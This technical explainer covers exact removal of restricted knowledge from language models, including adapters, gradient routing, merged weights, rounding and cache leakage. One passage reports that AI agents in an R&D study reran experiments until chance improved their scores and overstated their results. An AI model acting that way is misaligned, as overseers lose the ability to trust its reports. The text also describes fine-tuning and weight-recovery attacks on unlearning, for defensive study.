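| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Deleting the LoRA adapters was as effective as never training on the domains. Fine-tuning on the attacker's text raised the LoRA model's score by 0.05. It raised the filtered models' scores by the same amount, and they had nothing to recover, so the increase reflects what the models learned from that text. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most before fine-tuning, which raised its score from 0.46 to 0.91.

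We would expect the LoRA result from the argument about deletion, since nobody trained the frozen base on the restricted domains. We learn more from the experiment about performance and compute. With their adapters attached, the LoRA models came close to the baseline on the domains they kept, and training them took the compute of one run instead of five. Roland and colleagues caution that small domains and a single pass through the data suit LoRA, and that it might do worse with larger domains.

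#### Larger models

They repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data along with model size. In these runs they kept virology and removed the other three domains.

| Ratio on the removed domains | 50 million | 400 million | 800 million | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
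| GRAM | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Filtering, after fine-tuning | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| LoRA, after fine-tuning | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| GRAM, after fine-tuning | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

LoRA and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size, and the gap between the removed domains and the baseline widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language from any text, so it loses little when a domain is missing, while a larger model also learns things found only in that domain's documents.

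The improvement after fine-tuning is partly due to how the test was designed. The attacker always had half a million tokens per domain, which was about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest models and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more text would probably recover more from the 5-billion-weight models too. The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones in absolute terms.

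The two largest model sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's ratio on virology, the domain it kept, jumped to 1.51. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they accumulated updates during training, so it isn't evidence that GRAM improves at that size.

### When half the labels are missing

All of these results depend on knowing which documents belong to which domain. In another test on models with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so about half of each restricted domain went into the base model's training data. Based on the experiment's proportions, this was about 10 million tokens per domain, roughly the estimated size of compartment C.

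| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

After the researchers deleted the LoRA adapters, the base still predicted the restricted domains as well as the baseline had after 85% of its training. The base had learned most of what it would have from all the text by training on half of it, because each further document on the same subject adds less. A laboratory that keeps half of C's documents out of its base therefore can't assume it has kept out half the knowledge.

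Real training sets contain far more general text than these did, so C's documents would make up a smaller share and the base model might learn them less well. But C's most valuable secret may take up only a page, and an average over whole domains can't show whether a model learned one page.

#### How GRAM routes its updates

Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, beside each block for every restricted domain. In the 800-million-weight model, each block had 6,400 neurons and each module had 640. The layer sums the outputs of its block and any modules that are switched on.

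Ordinary training adjusts every weight after each batch of text. Gradient routing restricts which weights may change, depending on the batch's label. These are the rules from the main experiments, with the extra rule for missing labels:

| Batch | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Shared weights | Shared weights |
| General text, 20% of the time | Shared weights and one random module | Both |
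| Virology, 50% of the time | Shared weights and the virology module | Both |
| Virology, 50% of the time | Shared weights and the virology module | Virology module only |
| Unlabelled text | Shared weights and all modules | All of them |

Occasionally attaching a random module during training on general text teaches the model to work with or without one. To remove virology after training, the developer deletes its module.

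The last rule lets unlabelled virology papers change all the weights, yet GRAM scored far lower than LoRA on the removed domains. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, an effect proposed in earlier work on gradient routing. The virology module first learns virology from labelled papers. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module already predicts much of it, so most of the learning happens in the module rather than in the shared weights. An adapter trained after the base can't have this effect, because the base learned from the unlabelled papers before the adapter existed.

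When a module is trained matters more than what type of module it is. In a smaller test with complete labels, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the later adapters as groups of neurons. Changing the design hardly affected the results, but they differed between GRAM's training and adding adapters later.

Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score by 0.16, from 0.60 to 0.76. In the scaling test, it raised the score of the perfectly filtered model of the same size by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.66, so GRAM's rise alone doesn't show that much of the removed knowledge was still there. The comparison is rough because the two tests removed slightly different sets of domains, but it suggests that GRAM with half the labels left somewhat more knowledge in the model than perfect filtering would have, and that fine-tuning did not greatly widen the difference.

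#### What the tolerance costs

GRAM gives up exact removal to tolerate missing labels. Restricted text changes the shared weights in every unlabelled batch and in half of the labelled ones. It also affects them indirectly when a random module is attached for a batch of general text. The change to the shared weights then depends on the module's output, and therefore on what the module learned from restricted text. Even if the test results are good, deleting the module leaves shared weights that differ from what they would have been without the domain's text.

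A developer could close these routes by labelling every document, never letting restricted text change the shared weights and never attaching modules to general text. Deletion would then be exact if the other conditions for adapters also held. However, restricted text mislabelled as general would still change the shared weights directly, as it does with LoRA.

The model would also lose some quality. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text from a restricted topic changed the shared weights:

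| Share of restricted batches that changed the shared weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With full sharing, every score improved, including those on the removed topics. A short round of fine-tuning then brought the scores on those topics almost back to the baseline.

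GRAM suits a subject like hazardous biology, which appears in too many documents for anyone to label them all. A laboratory that keeps good records and needs a guarantee is better off with a frozen base and separate adapters. The laboratory also can't add GRAM to a base it has already trained, because the modules have to be there from the start.

The experiment removed labels at random, whereas a laboratory's errors would follow a pattern. C's early notes might all be unlabelled because they were written before the compartment had a name, or someone might have labelled all of C's memos and none of its code. C's module might then never learn to handle the unlabelled kind of text. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, and which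 could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

### Evidence from SGTM and NULLs

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption more directly with an earlier method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of each layer for the material to be removed. Text labelled as that material changes only the reserved weights, text labelled as general trains the model with those weights switched off, and unlabelled text trains all the weights.

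Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, which here was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though these are all tiny models. Like the scores for GRAM, leakage is an average, so it can't show whether one short secret remains in the model.

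The researchers then measured how much unlabelled text would change each part of the model. Spanish text would change the reserved weights much more than English text would, as absorption predicts. However, the two languages would change the shared weights by similar amounts, so the size of the updates does not fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in the shared weights. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

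SGTM also worked when the labels were naturally imperfect. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where some biology also appears in articles on medicine and chemistry. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to restore it, the same number as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. SGTM needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same quality on general subjects.

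*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) divides the training data much more finely. Its models, called NULLs, let a developer remove any one of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator, seeded with the article's title, picks 100 neurons from the pool for each article. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's 100 neurons, where few other articles disturb them. To remove the article, the developer stops using that selection or permanently sets those neurons to zero.

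In a model with 1 billion weights, this removed most facts that appeared only in the chosen article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining without the article did. In a separate test, Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of them. The model relearned the books at the same pace as one that had never seen them, while fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

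NULLs don't give exact removal either, because the 500 shared neurons learn from every article. Roland and colleagues note that, unlike GRAM, the method does not restrict those updates. Each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles, so setting 100 neurons to zero also removes a little of what the model learned from many other articles. If the developer only stops using that selection of neurons, the knowledge stays in the file, as it does with the switched-off matrices in S3T.

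The treatment of repeated facts matters most for the laboratory. If each document were its own source, removing all of C's documents would leave the two paragraphs that the manager pasted into the planning document. The laboratory would have to find and remove that document too. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling a request that matches no predefined source, such as one paragraph of a document, is still an open problem.

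### When an agent needs several compartments

If an agent has clearance for both A and C, adding their adapters together can reduce their quality, because each adapter learned to correct the base on its own. In the toy model, the base is 10, A's adapter brings the model to 13, and C's brings it to 16. Together they bring it to 19, which is wrong for both compartments.

Roland and colleagues measured this in models with 800 million weights. With only the virology adapter attached, the LoRA model scored 0.95 on both virology and general text. With all four adapters attached, it fell to 0.78 on virology and 0.76 on general text. GRAM lost much less, going from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text, though it had never trained with all four modules on labelled data. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. Part of the reason may be that GRAM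 sometimes trained on general text with a random module attached.

Adding adapters does not weaken the deletion guarantee, since the files stay separate. But a team unhappy with the results might train a joint adapter on the documents of A and C. To delete C, the laboratory would then have to delete the joint adapter as well as C's own.

### What a clean base can work out for itself

A base model that never trained on C's documents may still be able to produce the ideas in them. Exact removal guarantees only that the documents had no influence on the model.

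The results for single domains show how large this difference can be. When Roland and colleagues kept the virology adapter and deleted the other three, the LoRA model's ratio was 0.10 on Lisp code, 0.60 on nuclear physics and 0.72 on cybersecurity. The remaining model had never trained on documents from any of these three domains. General text contained almost nothing like Lisp, but the model learned from it much of what it needed to predict cybersecurity papers. Roland and colleagues say more generally that if a restricted skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them.

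The same thing happened with individual facts in the study of NULLs. A model retrained without an article could still answer some questions about facts that appeared only in that article. Ghosal and colleagues call these inferred facts, because the model could work them out from related articles.

Inferring a missing fact is easier than inventing a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested the harder task in October 2026. The researchers asked two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Neither model had seen a recent paper on SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and the researchers compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's.

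Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a correction for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, reproducing part of the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. Similarly, if the laboratory's base model had C's notes in its weights, it might not be able to use the method they describe unaided. A skilled researcher who got the central idea out of the model could do more with it.

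The experiment offers some reassurance that a clean base won't easily rediscover C's method, but it tested only one method. Other secrets may be closer to published work, and an agent with internet access, or with a hint from someone who has heard of the method, would start from a better position. Owen and Bye also report very fast progress over the past year. A second article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, but it acknowledges that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Searching for a better training method is partly such a task, because an agent can measure whether a model has improved.

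If the base model describes C's method correctly after the laboratory has deleted C's adapter, C's documents may have leaked into the base model's training data, or the model may have inferred the method from public research. To find out, the laboratory can put the same questions to a model of similar ability that cannot have been trained on the documents, such as one from another developer. If that model does equally well, the base model's answers are weak evidence of a leak. Details that nobody could derive, such as an internal project name or an arithmetic mistake from the original notes, are much stronger evidence.

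## Adapters merged into other weights

Even if the base model is clean, deleting C's adapter file removes nothing from a model that already contains the adapter's weights. Merging replaces each adapted matrix W with

W' = W + BA

and saves the result as an ordinary model. The new file has no separate part to delete, which is why Guarantee G2 holds only if nobody has merged the adapter.

### Why engineers merge adapters

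An unmerged LoRA adapter adds two small matrix multiplications to every layer it adapts. A merged model does the same amount of computation as the base model, so Hu and colleagues report that LoRA adds no delay once merged. An older kind of adapter, which inserts extra layers, slowed their GPT-2 model by 21% to 30% on single short requests.

The delay from an unmerged LoRA adapter can be substantial in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Hugging Face's LoRA guide says that the company's PEFT software computes the adapter's correction for every block, including the unused ones, and recommends merging to avoid this. Merging also simplifies serving, because a merged model can run on software that doesn't support adapters.

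Other engineers merge adapters to combine skills. They usually add a weighted sum of the adapters to the base weights, which *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) writes as W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂. *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) reports that combining adapters works markedly better than combining full sets of model weights.

The laboratory loses some access control when it merges C's adapter into other weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* notes that after a merge, a server can no longer pick a different adapter for each request. Everyone who can use the merged model gets C's knowledge, so to revoke one agent's right to C, the laboratory has to cut that agent off from the whole model.

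### Subtracting the adapter again

If the laboratory still has the original base model, it can delete the merged copy and load the base. This takes no arithmetic and restores the original weights exactly.

Suppose instead that someone overwrote the base model to save disk space, leaving only the merged model and the adapter file. Hu and colleagues suggest subtracting the adapter's update BA from the merged weights W' to get back the base weights W, as a quick way to switch between tasks. The algebra is correct, but computers round the numbers they store, so the subtraction may not recover W exactly.

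Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The values it can store are 0.0078125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1. If a weight is 1.0 and the adapter's correction is 0.003, the merged weight of 1.003 rounds to 1.0 and the correction is lost. Subtracting 0.003 to remove the adapter then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375, so the subtraction introduces an error into a weight that already equaled the original.

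| Original weight | Correction | Merged weight | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.99609375 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.003006 | 0.006 | 0.009033 | 0.003036 |

Subtraction restores the weight of 1.5 because the available values around it are evenly spaced. Rounding during the merge moves the merged weight at most half a step from its exact value, so the subtraction lands within half a step of the original and rounds back to it. Subtraction fails where the spacing changes, which happens at powers of two such as 1.0. It also fails when the correction makes a small weight several times larger, as in the last row, because larger values are farther apart and the weight loses its last digits.

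Most weights in a real model would probably return exactly to their original values, since corrections are usually small compared with the weights. The errors in the others are tiny, but they depend on C's adapter and therefore on C's documents. The result differs from the model the laboratory would have had without C, and its cryptographic fingerprint won't match the original's.

Rounding can also change how a merged model behaves. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a less precise bfloat16 base and found that only about 10% of the final activations stayed the same. Someone replied that some loss of precision was "inevitable".

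X addresses the same problem for undoing recent training steps, and proves that subtracting a stored change is exact only up to rounding. It proposes recording which bits of each weight changed, so that flipping them back restores every weight exactly. This would also work for a merge, but before compression the record is as large as the model, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights, so the laboratory could store the base instead. Anyone who has the base could also use the record to rebuild the merged model, so the record would be another copy of C's knowledge to delete.

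### When the merged model has been compressed

Quantization makes the rounding much coarser. In the earlier example of 4-bit rounding, the largest weight in a group was 0.8 and the stored values were 0.1 apart. Suppose a weight in that group is 0.312 and C's correction is 0.045. The merged weight is 0.357, which is stored as 0.4. Subtracting the correction from the stored value gives 0.355, which rounds to 0.4 again. Compressing the original base would have given 0.3, so the weight remains 0.1 too high even after C's correction is subtracted.

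C can even affect weights that its adapter did not change. The spacing depends on the largest weight in the group, so if merging raises that weight from 0.8 to 0.88, the spacing grows from 0.1 to 0.11. A neighbouring weight of 0.312 that the adapter did not change is then compressed to 0.33 instead of 0.3. To undo this, the laboratory needs the uncompressed base and has to compress it again.

*QA-LoRA* (2023) avoids the problem by training an adapter that shifts all the weights in a group by the same amount. A quantized file already stores an offset for each group, so merging changes only those offsets. If the laboratory saved the old offsets, which are much smaller than the model, it could restore them and recover the compressed base exactly. It would have to choose this kind of adapter before training.

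### Training after a merge

Teams often keep training a model after merging. For MiCA, a variant of LoRA for teaching a model new subject matter, Hugging Face's guide recommends merging the adapter and then instruction-tuning the merged model. After that, even with perfect arithmetic, subtracting the adapter doesn't produce the model that instruction tuning would have produced without it.

A model with a single weight w shows why. The base has w = 10, and merging C's correction of +6 makes it 16. A team then trains on a new document whose correct value is 20. The error is (w − 20)²/2, so its slope is w − 20. With a learning rate of 0.5, each gradient step is

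w ← w − 0.5 · (w − 20)

which moves the weight halfway to 20.

| | C's adapter merged in | Never merged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 18 | 15 |
| After step 2 | 19 | 17.5 |
| After subtracting 6 | 13 | |

Subtracting the original +6 gives 13, but the right answer is 17.5. The merged model started closer to 20, so its two steps added only 3, compared with 7.5 for the clean model. C's adapter influenced both steps, and subtracting the +6 does not remove that influence.

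In this model we can work out how much of C is left. Each step halves the difference between the two columns, so 6 shrinks to 3 and then to 1.5, and 19 − 1.5 is indeed 17.5. That calculation works because the slope changes at the same rate everywhere. In general, if u is the weight with C, v is the weight without C, g is the slope and η is the learning rate, one step changes the difference to

(u − v) − η · (g(u) − g(v))

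To calculate g(v) at every step, the laboratory would need v, and the only general way to find v is to run the training without C. The laboratory therefore has to go back to the base from before the merge and repeat the later training.

The example also makes forgetting look easier than it is. Two steps removed three quarters of C's correction, but real fine-tuning changes weights much more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same two steps would leave 5.88 of the original 6.

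Putting the later training in a new adapter does not solve this. An adapter trained on top of the merged model depends on C, just as B's adapter did in the earlier example, where C's adapter was attached while B's was being trained.

### Several adapters compressed into one

Adapters can also be merged with each other. X proposes combining many small adapters for speed, which it calls compaction. To delete a group, X's procedure removes the group's adapter from the model in use and from any compacted version. Whether the group can be removed from the combined file depends on how compaction works, which X does not specify.

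The laboratory could concatenate the thin matrices, turning three adapters of rank 16 into one of rank 48 whose product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃. The model then does fewer separate multiplications, and the laboratory can still delete C by removing its 16 columns from the combined B and its 16 rows from the combined A. But the combined file is as large as the three originals together.

To save space, the laboratory could add the three products and keep only the strongest directions of the sum, so that the combined adapter has a lower rank. In a small example, each adapter acts in one direction of its own, with strength 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, and the combined adapter can keep only two directions.

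| | A's direction | B's direction | C's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all three adapters | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Compacted to two directions | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| After subtracting C's adapter | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B compacted without C | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Adding C's adapter caused compaction to drop B's, and subtracting C's does not restore it. If C's strength had been 1, compaction would have dropped C's adapter instead. Subtracting it would then leave −1 in its direction, the negative of the knowledge the laboratory wanted to remove. Real adapters overlap, so most of the directions that survive compaction are mixtures of several compartments.

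Adding the thin matrices separately causes a similar problem. The product (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) contains the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which mix the two compartments and remain after subtracting B₂A₂.

Compaction is harmless as long as the laboratory keeps the separate adapters, because it can rebuild the combination without C and without any training. If the laboratory deleted them, it has to retrain A's and B's adapters from their documents.

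### Averages that allow exact removal

Averaging models causes less trouble because the formula can be fixed in advance. In the toy model, the base gives 13 with A's adapter, 8 with B's and 16 with C's, so the merged model, which averages the three, is 12.33. To remove C, the laboratory multiplies by three, subtracts 16 and divides by two, which gives 10.5, the average of 13 and 8. Apart from rounding, this is the merged model the laboratory would have had without C. The method also works for a weighted average if nobody used C's results to choose the weights.

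*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) describes a removal method based on this idea for hundreds or thousands of sources of data, which it calls tasks. The method fine-tunes a separate model on each task, adds up the changes to the weights and discards the separate models. To remove a task, it trains that task's model again and subtracts the resulting change to the weights. The second training run must produce exactly the same weights as the first, so it requires the same random seeds, software and hardware. It also requires the data, so a laboratory that had already deleted C's documents and adapter could no longer remove C from the sum.

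Plain averaging becomes useless with many tasks because their weight changes interfere with each other. When Kuo and colleagues merged models trained on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, the result answered no better than a model with no fine-tuning. Existing methods for reducing this interference require a lot of computation to remove a task. TIES-merging combines the models' changes to decide whether each weight should go up or down. TALL-masks gives each task a mask, a list of the merged weights it should use, calculated from the merged model. Removing one task can change every direction and every mask, so the developer has to retrain all the others.

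#### How SIFT-Masks works

Their method, SIFT-Masks (sign-fixed tuning masks), gives each task a mask that does not depend on the other tasks:

1. Before any training, draw a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight.
2. Fine-tune a model on each task. After every step, reset to zero any change that goes against the weight's sign.
3. Record which weights changed. This is the task's mask, and it takes one bit per weight.
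4. Average the changes from all the tasks and discard the separate models.
5. To answer a query for one task, apply only the averaged changes that its mask allows.

For example, suppose the signs for four weights are +, −, +, − and a task's training would change them by +4, +1, −2 and −3. The second and third changes have the wrong sign, so the task keeps +4, 0, 0 and −3, and its mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. To remove the task, the developer retrains the task's model, subtracts its changes from the total and deletes its mask. The other masks stay valid because they depend only on their own tasks and the random signs.

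On the TOFU authors, SIFT-Masks gave the correct answers a probability of 99%. On 100 medical papers, each treated as one task, it scored 80.7, compared with 51.9 for TALL-masks and 37.4 for plain averaging. In the largest test, each of 2,500 Reddit users was a task, and a model with 700 million weights and LoRA adapters predicted which forum a comment came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage | Tasks to retrain for one deletion |
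|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 86% | 95 GB | None |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3.01 GB | 1 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 74% | 38 MB | 2,499 |
| TALL-masks | 73% | 3.01 GB | 2,499 |
| Plain averaging | 59% | 38 MB | 1 |

Kuo and colleagues report that removing data with their method takes up to 250 times less compute than retraining one model on the remaining data. This figure comes from deleting 500 tasks one after another, which takes about 125,000 rounds of training, each on one task, with ordinary retraining and 499 with their method. It assumes that a model has to train on every remaining task, which they acknowledge is true only for some kinds of data. The advantage is smaller when measured in training steps. Their ordinary model trained for at most 800 steps and each separate model for 20, so one deletion takes up to 40 times fewer steps. Training 500 separate models takes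 10,000 steps at the start, so the method uses fewer steps in total only after about a dozen deletions.

Subtraction in floating-point arithmetic leaves the same small rounding errors as unmerging an adapter, although the paper calls the removal exact. A developer could avoid these errors by storing the changes as whole multiples of a tiny unit, because adding and subtracting whole numbers is exact.

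The laboratory has little reason to use SIFT-Masks for three compartments. Three separate adapters take up about 100 megabytes, and deleting one requires no retraining, documents or arithmetic. Merging also puts every compartment's contributions in the same weights. The masks only select among these contributions, which improves answers but doesn't protect any compartment's information from someone who has the file.

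### Recovering the base from merged copies

A laboratory that has lost its base model's weights may be able to reconstruct them without any adapter files. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed how in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, using several models made by merging different LoRA adapters into the same base. They presented the method as an attack, since a company might release only safety-trained versions of a model and assume that nobody can recover the original.

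The method relies on the fact that each adapter can change a matrix in only a few directions. A simpler case gives the idea. If three copies of a list read (5, 5, 9), (2, 5, 5) and (5, 8, 5), and each copy has at most one altered number, the original must be (5, 5, 5). For weight matrices, the method, called Spectral DeTuning, works as follows:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at the base.
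2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix, and keep only the r strongest directions of the difference. This estimates each adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its merged matrix, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker doesn't need training data or have to run the models. They don't need to know the adapters' ranks either, because they can usually work out the sum of two adapters' ranks from the difference between the merged matrices. Horwitz and colleagues used five merged models each for an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion weights, they used 12 models with ordinary fine-tuning or 8 with preference training. In the preference-trained case, the typical error per weight fell from about 0.00001 in the merged models to about 0.00000000001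 after recovery. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

This helps undo a merge only if the laboratory has enough merged models and their adapters differ. If every surviving copy contains C's adapter, the method may treat that adapter as part of the base, because it identifies the base by what the copies have in common. The method also depends on the changes being low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues expect recovery to be much harder for models whose weights were all fine-tuned, so a laboratory that trained its merged copies further can't rely on the method.

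The attack is more worrying for approximate unlearning because it could recover the suppressed material. Suppose the laboratory suppresses C's early notes with an unlearning adapter, merges the adapter into the base and deletes the original base. If it does this with a dozen settings and gives the merged models to different teams, someone who collects enough of them could reconstruct the original base, which still contains the notes. Releasing only one unlearned version avoids this particular attack.

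Anyone who has the base model and one merged copy can recover the adapter. Subtracting the base weights W from the merged weights W' gives BA, apart from rounding, and splitting BA into two thin matrices is a standard calculation. Deleting C's adapter file therefore achieves very little while the merged copy of C exists.

### Compartment C's merged copies

In the simplest case, the laboratory deletes the copy with C's adapter merged in, and the team that used it goes back to the original base, which the laboratory kept. If the team needs a fast model for work on compartment B, it can merge B's adapter into a fresh copy of the base. If the team compressed its merged model to 4 bits, the laboratory also deletes that version and compresses the base again.

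The work increases if the team spent a month training the merged model to use the laboratory's internal tools, because that training has to start again from the base, without any examples that C's agents wrote. If the laboratory also made a combined adapter from A, B and C, it has to build a new one from A and B and choose the weights again without C's test results.

If the base has been lost, the laboratory should first look for another copy of the same version, such as a backup or the developer's original download. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) found public adapters whose stated base did not match the version they were trained on, with nothing to warn the user. The laboratory should subtract C's adapter from the merged model only if it cannot find the right copy. Subtraction leaves rounding errors that are very unlikely to reveal C's method, so the model would be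 reasonable to use, but the laboratory could not call the removal exact.

Merged copies can be hard to find because they have the same size and layer names as the base. To find them, the laboratory can compare every model file with the base. If a file's adapted matrices differ from the base in only about 16 directions, someone probably merged an adapter of rank 16. If the differences also match BA from C's adapter, the file contains C. Checking for this match requires C's adapter, so the laboratory has to do it before deleting the adapter file.

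## Cached outputs, working files and saved answers

Suppose the laboratory has deleted C's adapter and every merged model that contains it. The saved work of C's agents is still there.

| What C's agents left behind | What it contains | What happens after the laboratory deletes the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention caches | Intermediate numbers that the model computed with C's adapter | The server keeps them until it needs the memory |
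| Running sessions | The conversation so far, with summaries and plans | An agent may continue on the base model with all of it still in the prompt |
| Stored responses | Finished answers, saved for repeated questions | The system returns them without running any model |
| Logs | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the probability of each token | Anyone with access can read them |
| Retrieval indexes | Searchable passages from C's documents and reports | Other agents can search them |
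| Agents' memory files | Notes that agents wrote for later sessions | The next agent loads them |
| Code, reports and summaries | C's method in working or written form | People and agents keep using them |

Deleting the adapter changes none of these. Attention caches eventually disappear by themselves, but the rest stay until somebody removes them.

Stored responses can leak even while C is open. If the system returns a saved answer to anyone who asks a similar question, an agent without access to C's adapter can receive an answer generated with it. A separate store for each compartment prevents this.

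### What an attention cache contains

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, each layer looks back at the earlier ones in a step called attention. The layer turns each token's list of numbers, h, into a key and a value:

k = W_K · h and v = W_V · h

The model then compares the newest token's query, a third list of numbers, with every key and averages the values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server saves them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

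If C's adapter corrects the key matrix, the key becomes

k = W_K · h + BA · h

As an example with single numbers, let W_K be 2, BA be 0.5 and h be 3. The base model's key is 6, and the key with the adapter is 7.5. After the laboratory deletes the adapter, the cache still contains 7.5. Someone who can read the server's memory and knows W_K and h can subtract 6 to get the adapter's contribution, 1.5. An adapter that doesn't change the key and value matrices still affects the cache, because it changes the h that each layer passes to the next.

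These caches are large. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each key and value, at two bytes per number, one token takes up about half a megabyte. The entries for 64 tokens take up as much space as C's whole adapter. Many newer models share keys and values within a layer, so they need less space.

### How serving systems tell adapters apart

Servers also reuse cache entries between requests. If two prompts begin with the same long instructions, the server has to process them only once. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how this works in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. It divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and gives each full block a fingerprint, computed from three things:

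- the fingerprint of the previous block
- the tokens in this block
- extra information, such as which adapter the request uses

A cached block matches a new request only if the request uses the same adapter and has the same text up to the end of that block. Requests to the base model or to A's adapter therefore don't match blocks that the server computed with C's adapter.

However, vLLM identifies the adapter only by its name. In the source code, the fingerprint includes the name but no version number or anything computed from the weights. Each adapter has a number that should be unique, but vLLM does not enforce this, and it treats two adapters as the same if their names match. Dynamo, a serving system from NVIDIA, seems to work similarly. Its documentation on docs.rs lists a function that computes part of the cache key from the adapter's name and an optional extra value called a salt.

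Adapter names keep cached blocks separate only if no name is reused. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes how to replace an adapter with new weights under the same name while the server is running. Suppose the laboratory retrains C's adapter without the partner's 20 withdrawn documents and loads it in place of the old one. The agents' usual instructions still have the same tokens and adapter name, so their fingerprints match the blocks from the old adapter. If the server has not cleared its cache, the new adapter uses keys and values that the old one computed, and the withdrawn documents still influence its answers.

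The instructions for replacing an adapter do not include clearing the cache. The old blocks probably have only a slight influence, which ends when the server discards them, but until then the system does not behave exactly like one that never had the 20 documents. The same thing could happen if the laboratory closed C and reused its name for another adapter.

If nobody reuses the name, later requests can't match C's blocks, but the blocks remain in memory. When vLLM needs space, it overwrites the least recently used blocks first, so C's may last much longer on a quiet server than on a busy one. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, vLLM has no setting for expiring blocks after a set time.

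The laboratory can easily avoid these problems by giving every version of an adapter a new name and restarting the servers when C closes. It also has to clear any part of the cache that the servers copied to main memory or disk. Alternatively, it can add a salt to each request, since vLLM lets requests share blocks only if their salts match. Salts were meant to stop one user from using response times to infer what another has sent, but a salt computed from the adapter's weights would also separate two versions with the same name.

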